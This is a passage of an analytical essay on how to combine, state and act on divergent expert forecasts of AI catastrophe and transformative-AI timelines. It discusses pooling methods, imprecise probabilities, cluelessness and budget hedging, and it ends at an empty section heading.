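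The geometric mean makes more sense if both groups are trying to measure the same quantity and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Another advantage is that the order of combining and updating doesn't affect the result. If new evidence multiplies everyone's odds by ten, combining the forecasts before or after the update gives 15%. With the arithmetic mean, combining first gives 53% and updating first gives 36%. Defenders of the arithmetic mean can reply that evidence of danger should also increase their trust in the group that expected danger, and that combining first has that effect.

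The geometric mean is much more sensitive than the arithmetic mean to forecasts near zero. If the skeptics had said one in a million instead of 0.12%, the arithmetic mean would still be 10%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.05%. A single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean zero, regardless of the other forecasts. The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, since a skeptic with equal weight can never bring it below half of the other side's forecast.

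Neither method requires equal weights, and the choice of weights matters as much as the choice of method:

| Weight on the concerned group | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 18% | 13% |

Success on ordinary questions can't settle which method to use for combining forecasts of AI catastrophe. For forecasts of 60% and 70%, the arithmetic mean is 65.0% and the geometric mean of odds is equivalent to 65.2%, so the two methods give nearly the same result. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent contests and research, reports that 86% of the winning AI systems in one contest combined several forecasts. The case for combining is strong, but the resolved questions in such contests rarely involve forecasts as far apart as 20% and 0.12%.

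Forecasters often adjust the combined number as well. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds a different clue that takes them to 70%. Someone with both clues should multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and reach 84%, but averaging leaves the answer at 70%. Pushing the combined forecast away from 50%, known as extremizing, corrects for this. A common version, Platt scaling, fits two constants to past results:

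New log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

When a is greater than 1, the forecast becomes more extreme. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, found that simple averaging was hard to beat, and used Platt scaling partly because language models tend to hedge. But nobody can fit a and b to past AI catastrophes. The participants had also spent eight weeks sharing what they knew, so there was little reason to make the forecast more extreme on the grounds that each group had different information.

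The arithmetic mean is easier to defend for these two groups. They still disagreed about how the world works after discussing the same material, so their forecasts are more like predictions from two rival theories than two noisy readings from one instrument. An observer who finds both worldviews equally credible should therefore be near 10%. But the even split between the groups reflects how the researchers recruited participants, not how expert opinion divides, so it gives no reason to find the worldviews equally credible.

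Like Thorstad's estimate, the skeptics' estimate requires them to be very confident. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% can give at most a 0.6% chance to the theory that the risk is 20%. The concerned group's 20% doesn't require the same confidence, because they could favor a higher figure, doubt it a good deal, and average it with lower ones.

### When many experts share the same errors

Adding experts helps only if their errors are at least partly independent. If 99 people each have a 60% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all rely on the same source, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. Elga accepts that the views of 99 peers should far outweigh a person's own opinion, but only if the peers reached their conclusions independently.

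For numerical estimates, a simple formula gives the number of independent experts that a group is worth. If n experts are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ:

Equivalent number of independent experts = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A hundred experts provide about as much information as nine independent ones if the correlation between their errors is 0.1, and as much as two if it is 0.5. Nobody has measured this correlation for estimates of AI catastrophe, but the concerned participants came through overlapping networks, and most of the skeptics had earned their reputations on similar questions. Eleven members of either group therefore probably provide much less information than eleven independent experts would.

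Agreement can be misleading. Experts and superforecasters made similar forecasts of how long a task AI would be able to complete by the end of 2026, and AI had nearly reached both figures within three weeks. When forecasts differ, people at least know that somebody is wrong. The odds at 20% are about 208 times the odds at 0.12%, so whatever the right credence is, at least one of the groups has odds that are too high or too low by a factor of 14 or more.

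### Ord's argument for broad timelines

In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord applies this kind of reasoning to dates. He argues that because experts continue to disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of years. One reason is that a narrow range leaves very little chance that some equally capable people see the matter more clearly than you do, although a true peer does so half the time. The other is that many of the experts have broad distributions themselves.

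Ord's example of the second point is Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of short timelines. In the distribution Ord cites, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI to match top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of this happening by then. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also compares the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians differed greatly but their distributions overlapped, and Ord suggests that simply mixing the three would be a reasonable approach.

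An invented example separates the two reasons. Three experts have medians of 4, 10 and 20 years from now. In one version each is very unsure, and in the other each is confident. The table gives 80% intervals in years, assuming that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution:

| | First expert | Second expert | Third expert | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure experts | 1–14 | 3–36 | 6–72 | 2–43 |
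| Confident experts | 3–6 | 7–15 | 14–29 | 3–23 |

Ord concludes that disagreement is enough to produce a broad range even when every expert is confident, and this holds in both versions. It also holds when a reader trusts some experts more than others. A reader who gives the first confident expert 80% of the weight and the others 10% each still has an 80% interval of 3 to 14 years instead of 3 to 6.

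The argument depends on mixing the forecasts, which treats the experts as holding rival theories. If the three unsure experts' forecasts were instead independent measurements of the same date, combining them would give an interval of 4 to 19 years, proportionally narrower than any one expert's. Roodman made the same distinction about Cotra's biological anchors. Timeline experts mostly study the same models, benchmarks and spending figures, so their errors are unlikely to be independent, and a mixture is the safer choice. But Ord also praises them for bringing insights from different fields. To the extent that their evidence is independent, a reader should combine it and narrow the range.

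Informed people usually come to agree on easy questions, so lasting disagreement is evidence that a question is hard. But disagreement can have other causes. Experts may mean different things by AGI, and some have commercial or personal reasons to favor a particular date. Journalists tend to quote people with striking opinions, so public debate can look more divided than the field. A reader should therefore mix forecasts of the same milestone, as Ord does with the three from 2023, and choose the experts before looking at their answers.

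The experts have also responded to the evidence. Metaculus forecasts of the time remaining until AGI fell from about 50 years to about five over a five-year period, and since 2023 Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later while Erdil's has moved earlier. If their distributions keep converging, Ord's argument will justify a narrower distribution than it does now. It never justified spreading probability evenly, and Ord's own distribution gives more probability to the next decade than to any later one.

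### How much of the uncertainty is disagreement

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* measures how much of the spread in expert opinion comes from disagreement between people and how much from each person's own doubt. The researchers fit a distribution to the percentiles each expert gives, mix the distributions and divide the variance in two:

Total variance = average of each expert's own variance + variance of the experts' average forecasts

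Across all the questions on which experts could express uncertainty, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variance, and the experts' own uncertainty for 49%. Disagreement accounted for 59% of the variance on the question of how much revenue from new drugs in 2027 would come from drugs discovered with AI, and 47% on the question of what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030.

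The mixture for work hours had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, so its variance is 484. The experts' own uncertainty contributes 53% of that, or about 257. If every expert adopted the same average forecast but kept their own doubts, the standard deviation would fall only from 22 points to 16. A reader who found out which expert to trust would typically still have most of the original uncertainty, which supports Ord's second reason.

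These figures depend on assumptions about the tails of each expert's distribution, because the experts gave only three percentiles. The mixture describes the range of opinion but may not be the best forecast. The report cites research showing that a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts is itself miscalibrated.

A person's profession reveals little about which side of a disagreement they will be on. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public, and found that views differed much less between these groups than within them. Experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they had different views of what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they had different views of how fast AI would improve. Similarly, both sides in the adversarial collaboration thought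 very capable AI was likely by 2100 but disagreed about what would follow.

Neither part of the variance includes an error that the experts share, such as the panel's underestimate of progress on FrontierMath.

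## Whether to state one probability, a range or none

Averaging 20% and 0.12% gives about 10%, which hides how far apart the two groups were. A forecaster could instead report the whole range, or decline to give a number because none is reliable enough to act on.

### The evidence for precise numbers

People who avoid exact probabilities often say that nobody can tell a 60% chance from a 70% one. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. They rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a wider band and measured how much worse the Brier scores became. With three equal bands, for instance, forecasts of 70% and 95% both become 83%. If people's finer distinctions were only noise, rounding would not worsen the scores, and it might even improve them by making overconfident forecasts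 less extreme.

| Bands | Median increase in Brier score, all forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal bands | 22% | 142% |
| Three equal bands | 7.3% | 55% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.2% | 10% |
| Seven unequal bands, as American intelligence guidelines recommend | 0.9% | 1.7% |

The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 probability bands, each about nine percentage points wide. Working in a team and an hour's training in probability each increased the number of bands a person could use. Education and numeracy made no clear difference once the researchers controlled for accuracy.

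Rounding estimates of AI risk to the midpoints of seven equal bands would turn both 0.12% and 10% into 7%, which would hide most of the dispute. When Friedman and colleagues rounded superforecasters' forecasts, accuracy fell most for those below about 14% or above 86%, so superforecasters could apparently tell a 2% chance from a 7% one. For forecasters as a whole, rounding these extreme forecasts slightly improved the median score. The forecasts were made an average of 76 days before the question closed. The results are therefore good evidence against vagueness on short-term questions, but not evidence that anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk over 75 years.

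### Elga's two bets

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) argues that a perfectly rational person would have a single probability even when the evidence is hard to interpret. In Elga's example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Giving an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems absurd, and many philosophers think a range such as 10% to 80% fits the evidence better.

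His argument uses two bets on a claim such as "it will rain tomorrow". A person learns about both in advance and receives the offers one after the other:

- Bet A: lose $10 if it rains, win $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: win $15 if it rains, lose $10 if it doesn't.

Anyone who accepts both bets is certain to gain $5. If p is the probability of rain, the expected gain is 15 − 25p dollars from Bet A and 25p − 10 dollars from Bet B. Bet A has a positive expected gain when p is below 60%, and Bet B when p is above 40%, so a person with a single probability will always accept at least one. For someone with a range of 10% to 80%, the expected gain runs from −$5 to $12.50 on Bet A and from −$7.50 to $10 on Bet B. If people are allowed to refuse any bet that has an expected loss at some probability in their range, this person may refuse both and give up a certain $5.

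Elga considers several ways to avoid this result. The person could bet as if the probability were 45%, the middle of the range, but then the evidence would determine exact betting odds. Refusing Bet A could narrow the range to 60–80%, so that the person has to accept Bet B, but refusing a bet is not evidence of rain. Or it could be irrational to refuse both bets but rational to refuse either one alone. Then someone who has refused Bet A must accept Bet B, while someone with the same beliefs who was never offered Bet A may refuse Bet B, even though it has the same payoffs for both people.

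In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded that his argument fails against one rule, which is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Someone who follows this rule and thinks ahead will accept both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue more generally that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people who hold ranges of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

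Elga's argument shows that people who use ranges need a rule for acting on them. But it doesn't help anyone choose a number, and Elga allows that the same evidence may permit more than one. Judged only by the two bets, someone who puts AI risk at 0.12% and someone who puts it at 20% could both be perfectly rational.

### Acting on a range

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a set of probabilities to a committee whose members together represent one person's beliefs. Each member has precise probabilities for everything and updates them by Bayes' rule, separately from the other members. The philosopher James Joyce defends such sets as "the proper response to unspecific evidence". On this view, even a clever forecaster who states a single number claims more than the evidence supports.

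Joyce recommends a range for only some unknowns. One exception is a coin drawn from an urn of biased coins, in which every coin that favors one side has a counterpart that favors the other equally. *What determines membership of the representor in the UEV model?* reports that Joyce accepts a probability of exactly 50% for heads in this case, because the possibilities are symmetric. The possibilities for AI are not symmetric in this way.

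Suppose a government's range for an AI catastrophe is 0.1% to 20%. The catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a precaution that costs 1 unit would halve the risk. A half measure would cost 0.6 units and remove a quarter of the risk. If p is the risk without any precaution, the expected costs are:

| Option | Expected cost | If p is 0.1% | If p is 2% | If p is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 100p | 0.1 | 2 | 20 |
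| Half measure | 0.6 + 75p | 0.68 | 2.1 | 15.6 |
| Full precaution | 1 + 50p | 1.05 | 2 | 11 |

Committee members above 2% favor the full precaution and those below 2% favor none. Philosophers have proposed several rules for such cases:

- The maximality rule excludes an option only if every member prefers some other single option to it. All three options survive.
- Isaac Levi's rule allows only options that at least one member considers best. This excludes the half measure, which is never the cheapest.
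- The worst-case rule picks the option whose highest expected cost is lowest, which is the full precaution.
- The midpoint rule uses the middle of the range. The ordinary midpoint, about 10%, favors the full precaution, but the midpoint on a logarithmic scale of odds is about 1.6% and favors none.

Every rule has a serious drawback. Maximality permits the government to choose any option here, and its verdict can change abruptly. If the lowest estimate rose from 1.9% to 2.1%, the full precaution would go from optional to required. The worst-case rule bases the decision on the highest estimate, and would justify spending up to 10 units to halve the risk even if every other estimate were 0.1%. The midpoint rule requires choosing a scale, and that choice can reverse the decision.

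*Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026), which announced the winners of an essay competition, includes a proposal by Magnus Vinding to replace yes-or-no verdicts with degrees. One version divides the gap between the midpoints of two options' expected-value ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. In the example, the full precaution beats no precaution by 4.0/14.9, or 0.27, on a scale where 1 means the ranges just stop overlapping. This avoids the sudden jump between yes and no, but someone still has to decide where the ranges end and whether 0.27 is enough to act on.

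A range is most useful when every probability in it would lead to the same decision. If a government would choose the same policy at any probability from 0.1% to 20%, it could adopt that policy without settling on a number.

### Learning that widens the range

New information can turn a precise probability into a range, an effect called dilation. Suppose you think the probability that a company has secretly built a dangerous AI system is between 10% and 80%. An insider who knows the truth tosses a fair coin where you can't see it. The insider will tell you only whether the coin "matches" the truth, which means heads if the company has built the system and tails if it hasn't.

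Let x be one committee member's probability that the company has built it. Then:

P(match) = x × ½ + (1 − x) × ½ = ½

P(heads | match) = (x × ½) / ½ = x

P(heads | no match) = 1 − x

Before the insider speaks, every member gives heads exactly 50%. If the answer is "match", the range for heads becomes 10% to 80%, and if it is "no match", the range becomes 20% to 90%. You know in advance that either answer will widen your range for heads without giving you any information about the company.

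Roger White devised a coin puzzle of this kind as an objection to ranges. Topey's *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* argues that the puzzle leads to inconsistent beliefs if people should also match today's credences to the ones they expect to hold later. Joyce accepts the widening. Once you hear "match", the coin landed heads if and only if the company has built the system, so you should be equally unsure about both. Each member also obeys the averaging rule, because the average of x and 1 − x is 50%.

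That is a good defense of the beliefs, but their effect on decisions is harder to accept. Suppose you can buy a ticket for $4 that pays $10 if the coin landed heads. Before the insider speaks, every member values the ticket at $5, so you expect to gain $1 by buying it. Afterwards its lowest value is $1 or $2, depending on the answer, and under the worst-case rule you would refuse it. Someone who follows that rule and foresees this would pay up to $1 not to hear the insider. Elga notes this weakness in the one rule that escaped his argument. A regulator who followed the rule could have a reason to turn away ambiguous test results.

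### Ranges that evidence can't move

A range can also be too wide to learn from. If evidence is ten times as likely when a catastrophe is coming as when it isn't, a range of 0.1% to 20% becomes 1% to 71%, and the odds at the top are still about 250 times the odds at the bottom. But if the evidence were just over 20 times as likely, even the lowest probability would pass 2%, and the full precaution would be favored across the whole range.

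But if the range started at one in a billion, reaching the same agreement would take a likelihood ratio of more than 20 million. If it included every probability between 0 and 1, no amount of ordinary evidence would change it. Philosophers call this belief inertia. It is a problem for defenders of ranges because the widest range seems to be the most accurate way to describe knowing nothing.

Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that belief inertia is not a problem for a large class of sets of priors. One remedy is to limit how strongly the priors in a set can resist new evidence. Suppose they are different beta distributions, the kind Davidson used, but each gives its starting assumptions the weight of s imaginary trials. After h successes in n real trials, their estimates of the chance of success on the next trial range from h/(n + s) to (h + s)/(n + s), a width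 of s/(n + s). If s is 2, a hundred trials narrow the range from 100 percentage points to about two.

A forecaster can start with a range of probabilities and narrow it by observing many trials. This works for coins and routine accidents, but nobody will observe a hundred trials of transformative AI. The range for an AI catastrophe will therefore depend mainly on which starting probabilities the forecaster chose to include. Someone who reports 0.1% to 20% needs to defend both the lower and the upper limit.

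Ranges are also harder to score. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, draw on a proof that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. A contest can pay people to report their real credence when it is a single number, but not when it is a range.

### Declining to give a number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on any probability of extinction from AI. In their July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept such forecasts as an academic exercise and as a possible help to private decision makers. But a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of the three ways to justify a probability works for AI extinction risk.

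Induction relies on reference classes. A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it counts as similar, and that is precise enough for its purposes. For AI, forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. According to the essay, we can't infer from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

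**Deduction** relies on a trusted model. No one has seen a very large asteroid hit the Earth, but scientists can estimate the risk by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and using nuclear test data to work out how large an impact would ruin global agriculture. AI risk depends on technology and governance, for which no comparable model exists.

Only subjective judgment remains, and it varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph. Narayanan and Kapoor found that participants' written reasons contained speculation instead of quantitative models. They also think officials turn the numbers back into vague impressions. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her 15% estimate of doom techno-optimistic.

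They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. They add that scoring rules penalize underestimates of rare disasters so severely that an unsure forecaster should report the top of their range. As the essay's own footnote indicates, this is wrong for proper scoring rules, which reward reporting the mean. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk is 0.1%, and otherwise thinks it is 20%, should report 2.1%. That is far above the most likely value, but it is the right figure for weighing costs and benefits.

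A government that weighs expected costs and rejects the full precaution in the example acts as if the risk were below 2%, even if it declines to give a number. Stating the number lets others challenge it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately.

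A government's decision implies a probability only if the government decides by weighing expected costs. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that legitimacy comes before cost-benefit analysis, so people who want to restrict AI have to prove their case. But a government that lets companies build a possibly dangerous technology also exposes people to a risk they never agreed to, and they can ask for a justification too.

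The essay itself also compares risks when it says that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. One reader asked how its authors could be confident of this if estimates of the risk are so unreliable. The essay advises governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader replied that the policies should also be good if the risk is high.

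Another reader pointed out that it is unclear what the number measures. Asteroid risk has a natural baseline, which is what would happen if nobody tried to deflect asteroids. AI risk has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to say that a bare number deserves no authority, and their request that forecasters explain their methods is reasonable. Their advice on whom to trust has held up less well. They said that if anyone's estimates deserved weight, it was the superforecasters', but the experts' forecasts of AI progress have since proved more accurate, though this is little evidence of whose estimates of extinction risk are better.

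### Cluelessness

Even if everyone agreed on the size of the risk, they would still face what the philosopher Hilary Greaves calls complex cluelessness, in which there are reasons to expect an action's long-run effects to be better than the alternative's, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Helping a stranger cross the road is a simpler case. It changes whom the stranger meets and eventually who is born, with unknowable effects over centuries, but people can reasonably ignore these effects because there is no reason to expect them to be good rather than bad.

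AI policies often fit this description. Suppose everyone agrees that the risk is exactly 20%, but the full precaution might slow careful companies more than careless ones. Some committee members think the precaution would lower the risk by ten percentage points, and others think it would raise the risk by five. After subtracting the cost of 1 unit, the expected benefit ranges from −6 to 9 units. In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), Andreas Mogensen argues that if people follow the maximality rule in such cases, many of the priorities proposed by effective altruists are hard to justify.

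Anthony DiGiovanni has developed the most sweeping version of this argument. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) starts from unawareness, which means that people picture many possible futures only roughly and haven't thought of others at all. The argument concerns impartial altruism, which counts everyone's welfare equally, however distant they are in space or time:

1. To prefer one action to another on these grounds, people need reason to expect that an ideal reasoner with their evidence would give it a higher expected value.
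2. If people's picture of the consequences is too rough, any such comparison is arbitrary.
3. People's picture of the consequences across the whole future is that rough.

So nobody has an impartial reason, on balance, to prefer one action to another. People can still act for other reasons, such as honesty or compassion. Reserving some probability for unlisted possibilities doesn't solve the problem, because a person still wouldn't know whether an action makes the good ones or the bad ones more likely.

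The philosopher William MacAskill replies that unknown good and bad effects cancel out on average. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether the net effect is good or bad is no reason to think the effects balance exactly. Another reader objects that any information that upsets the balance should change the estimate. DiGiovanni responds that the information supports changing the estimate in several directions, with no clear net result. In 2025 Greaves and MacAskill argued that unawareness threatens expected value no more than ordinary uncertainty does, since people can make trade-offs in both cases. DiGiovanni thinks a trade-off requires outcomes that people can describe precisely, which unawareness rules out.

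Gregory Lewis, who defended epistemic modesty, makes the more practical objection that people do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, so their guesses about which actions are better should also be worth something. The results on precision support his argument a little, because they show that forecasters' judgments contain more information than skeptics had assumed. But those forecasters could learn from questions that resolved within months, whereas nobody has ever checked a guess about an action's total effects over thousands of years.

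In August 2026 the competition that Vinding entered attracted 76 essays on DiGiovanni's argument. Elliott Thornley's winning essay showed that even a deeply divided committee can rule out some actions. In the earlier example, tossing a coin between full precaution and none has an expected cost of 0.5 + 75p, compared with 0.6 + 75p for the half measure. The coin toss has the lower expected cost for every member, so the committee should prefer it.

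Thornley then suggested choosing an action that is uniquely best according to at least one member. One judge found this too weak a reason to act, because the same action may be terrible according to another member. For example, working for a relatively responsible AI company could be best according to one member, while according to another it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause. Aldred and Tremlett report that the essays did not significantly change the judges' minds, but DiGiovanni and Mogensen were two of the three judges.

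The second premise is the hardest to settle. Grilo (2026), in a post about Elga's paper, rejects DiGiovanni's conclusion because it relies on imprecise probabilities. Using a single number would satisfy Elga but would not make that number less arbitrary. Someone who thinks a slight lean is enough to act on can still reject the premise, as people do when they choose a career or a spouse without being able to foresee most of the consequences. DiGiovanni replies that such choices are less sensitive to arbitrary guesses.

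DiGiovanni's conclusion also does not necessarily apply to a government that cares mainly about people alive today. DiGiovanni accepts that people can trust their comparisons on a smaller scale when they understand how a strategy works and similar strategies have succeeded before. Vaccination programs meet both conditions. Limits on training advanced AI have no comparable record, so even a government that plans only thirty years ahead has to rely heavily on judgment about whether those limits would help.

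## Planning under wide uncertainty, and what overconfidence costs

A government still has to divide its budget and hire staff this year, even if it can't decide how likely transformative AI is. Planners often prepare for the middle of a forecast or for its most likely outcome. For transformative AI, this ignores most of the forecast, because credible dates for its arrival run from next year to the next century.

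### Ord's distribution and his advice

Ord's March 2026 distribution, in the essay for Forethought, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. Someone who prepared only for 2038 would therefore have an even chance of being too late.

Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution into American presidential terms to show the uncertainty that a single date leaves out. Under this distribution, AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks has a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A planner who assumed the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three.

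Ord's first piece of advice is to hedge against the early arrival of transformative AI, when the world will be least prepared, by giving that scenario more effort than its probability alone would justify. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this, but he worries that people who already work on AI risk have, as a group, gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival.

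The rest of Ord's advice is for the case where transformative AI arrives late. If it arrives in 2035, a different president will be in office, other companies may lead the field, and China may have built its own chip industry or invaded Taiwan. Ord therefore recommends doing less work tailored to today's politics and compromising less with whoever holds power now. He also suggests spending less time on daily AI news.

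### Work that takes years to pay off

Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might arrive too soon for the book to matter. After it came out, he believed for a time that there was not enough time left for another book. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI only a 1 in 5 chance of arriving sooner, so a new book would keep 80% of its expected value.

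The same calculation works for any project that is worthless if AI arrives first and keeps its full value otherwise:

Share of value kept = 1 − chance that AI arrives before the project pays off

| Years until the project pays off | Chance that AI arrives first, on Ord's distribution | How much better it must be than a project that pays off at once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 5 | 20% | 1.25 times |
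| 12 | 50% | 2 times |

These are low bars for founding an organization or a field of research. In 2009, Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined. But the bar depends on whose distribution a person uses. On the Kokotajlo distribution that Ord cites, AI has a 63% chance of arriving before January 2033, so a project that takes until then has to be 2.7 times as good.

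Ord also accepts that AI safety work is worth more now, while few people do it. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it would still be best about half the time after allowing for all this.

### Whether the evidence since March has moved him

In July 2026 Ord gave the podcast host Robert Wiblin the same median of 2038. He could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, but thought that self-improving AI would probably not cause explosive progress. He argued that even a superintelligent system might resemble a brilliant graduate and need six months to 20 years to learn a senior job.

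That interview came four months before METR's report on Anthropic, which others found more persuasive than anything available in July. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) described updating strongly towards shorter timelines and moderately towards an intelligence explosion. Earlier in the year, in his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt had raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%.

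Ord's figures can show how far such evidence should move someone who shared his view. Suppose METR's findings are three times as likely if transformative AI arrives within five years of March 2026 as they are if it doesn't. The odds of early arrival then rise from 1:4 (20%) to 3:4 (43%). If the relative probabilities of the later dates stay the same, the median moves from 2038 to about 2033. A five-year project keeps 57% of its value instead of 80%.

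This is a large change, but the distribution is still broad, with a 36% chance of arrival after 2038. Naam's figures on messy work inside AI companies are a reason to use a ratio below three. The new evidence therefore weakens the case for slow projects but doesn't remove it.

### Dividing a budget between early and late arrival

Take a foundation that thinks AI will arrive early with 20% probability and late with 80%. Work aimed at the early case is useless in the late case, and the reverse. Returns follow a square root, so quadrupling the spending on either case only doubles what it achieves. Early work matters three times as much, because fewer people are doing it and the world is less prepared. If x is the share of the budget spent on the early case:

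Expected value = 0.2 × 3 × √x + 0.8 × √(1 − x) = 0.6√x + 0.8√(1 − x)

The value is highest when the last dollar spent on each case adds the same amount, which requires:

0.6/√x = 0.8/√(1 − x)

x/(1 − x) = (0.6/0.8)² = 0.5625, so x = 36%

The expected value of this plan is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. A planner who prepares only for the more likely case spends nothing on early arrival and gets 0.8, a loss of 20%. One who is certain AI will come early spends everything on that case and gets 0.6, a loss of 40%.

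Small errors do much less harm. Any early share between 20% and 50% gives at least 98% of the best result, so the foundation can avoid most of the loss without a precise probability, as long as it doesn't treat either case as certain.

The best share is more sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Best share for the early case |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Early arrival has a 10% chance | 10% |
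| Early arrival has a 40% chance | 80% |
| Early work matters no more than late work | 6% |
| A dollar of early work also does 25 cents' worth of late work | 57% |
| A dollar of early work also does 50 cents' worth of late work | 100% |

Without the factor of three, the early case would get only 6%, so most of the hedge comes from a judgment about how much early work matters. The last two rows matter just as much to the dispute over Ord's advice, in which the two sides could agree on every date and still divide the money differently. People who want nearly everyone to work on early arrival can argue that such work will still be useful if AI comes late, whereas a half-built institution is no use if AI comes early. Ord, however, expects the world to change so much by 2035 that work fitted to present conditions will lose much of its value.

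The best plan also depends on diminishing returns. Without them, each unit of budget would return 0.6 in the early case and 0.8 in the late case, so the best plan would spend nothing on early arrival even though it took the whole distribution into account. One person's career may be closer to this situation, since half a medical degree is worth much less than half of a full one. Ord accordingly told Wiblin that individuals can specialize in one period, as long as the community covers the others.

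### What overconfidence has cost

Institutions that prepare only for the case they expect can be badly unprepared for a similar one. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that Britain had planned mainly for an influenza pandemic and that its plans were inadequate for Covid-19.

Calling a risk negligible also makes warnings easier to dismiss. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, found that NASA managers put the chance of a fatal failure at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The night before Challenger's final launch, engineers at the company that built the booster rockets advised against flying in the cold, and managers overruled them.

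AI companies have made similar judgments on thin evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. The risk may still have been low, and METR later agreed that it was low for the company's July models. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's next report, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse.

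Expecting AI too soon can also lead people to abandon long-term work. Ord's belief that he had no time for another book is a small example. Abrupt changes of opinion make this more likely. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), the host recalls recording a video about why many experts had longer timelines than a year before. By the time he published it, opinion was already shifting back toward shorter timelines. A research group that changed its five-year plan with each such shift would never complete a plan.

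A forecaster who names a year also risks losing credibility when it passes. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1973, in a report for Britain's science funders, the mathematician James Lighthill compared the field's results with its promises, and British support for AI research shrank sharply afterwards.

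Ord expects something similar in 2027, because many people heard of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction instead of an illustrative scenario. He observes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. Kokotajlo's own dates show how much a single forecast can change. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020 (both rough reconstructions), then 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022.

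Another predicted date is about to pass. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. This AI would match or exceed the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives reasons for doubting the prediction, and its author knew of no other AI company with an official date. AI has since solved famous problems in mathematics, but Anthropic's prediction about most disciplines is much broader.

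Forecasters can better protect their credibility by giving two probabilities instead of one date. Ord could say that transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years and a 50% chance of arriving by 2038. If 2027 then passed without transformative AI, that would do little to discredit him. But a vivid date gets more attention, which is partly why *AI 2027* was influential.

### Robust decision making

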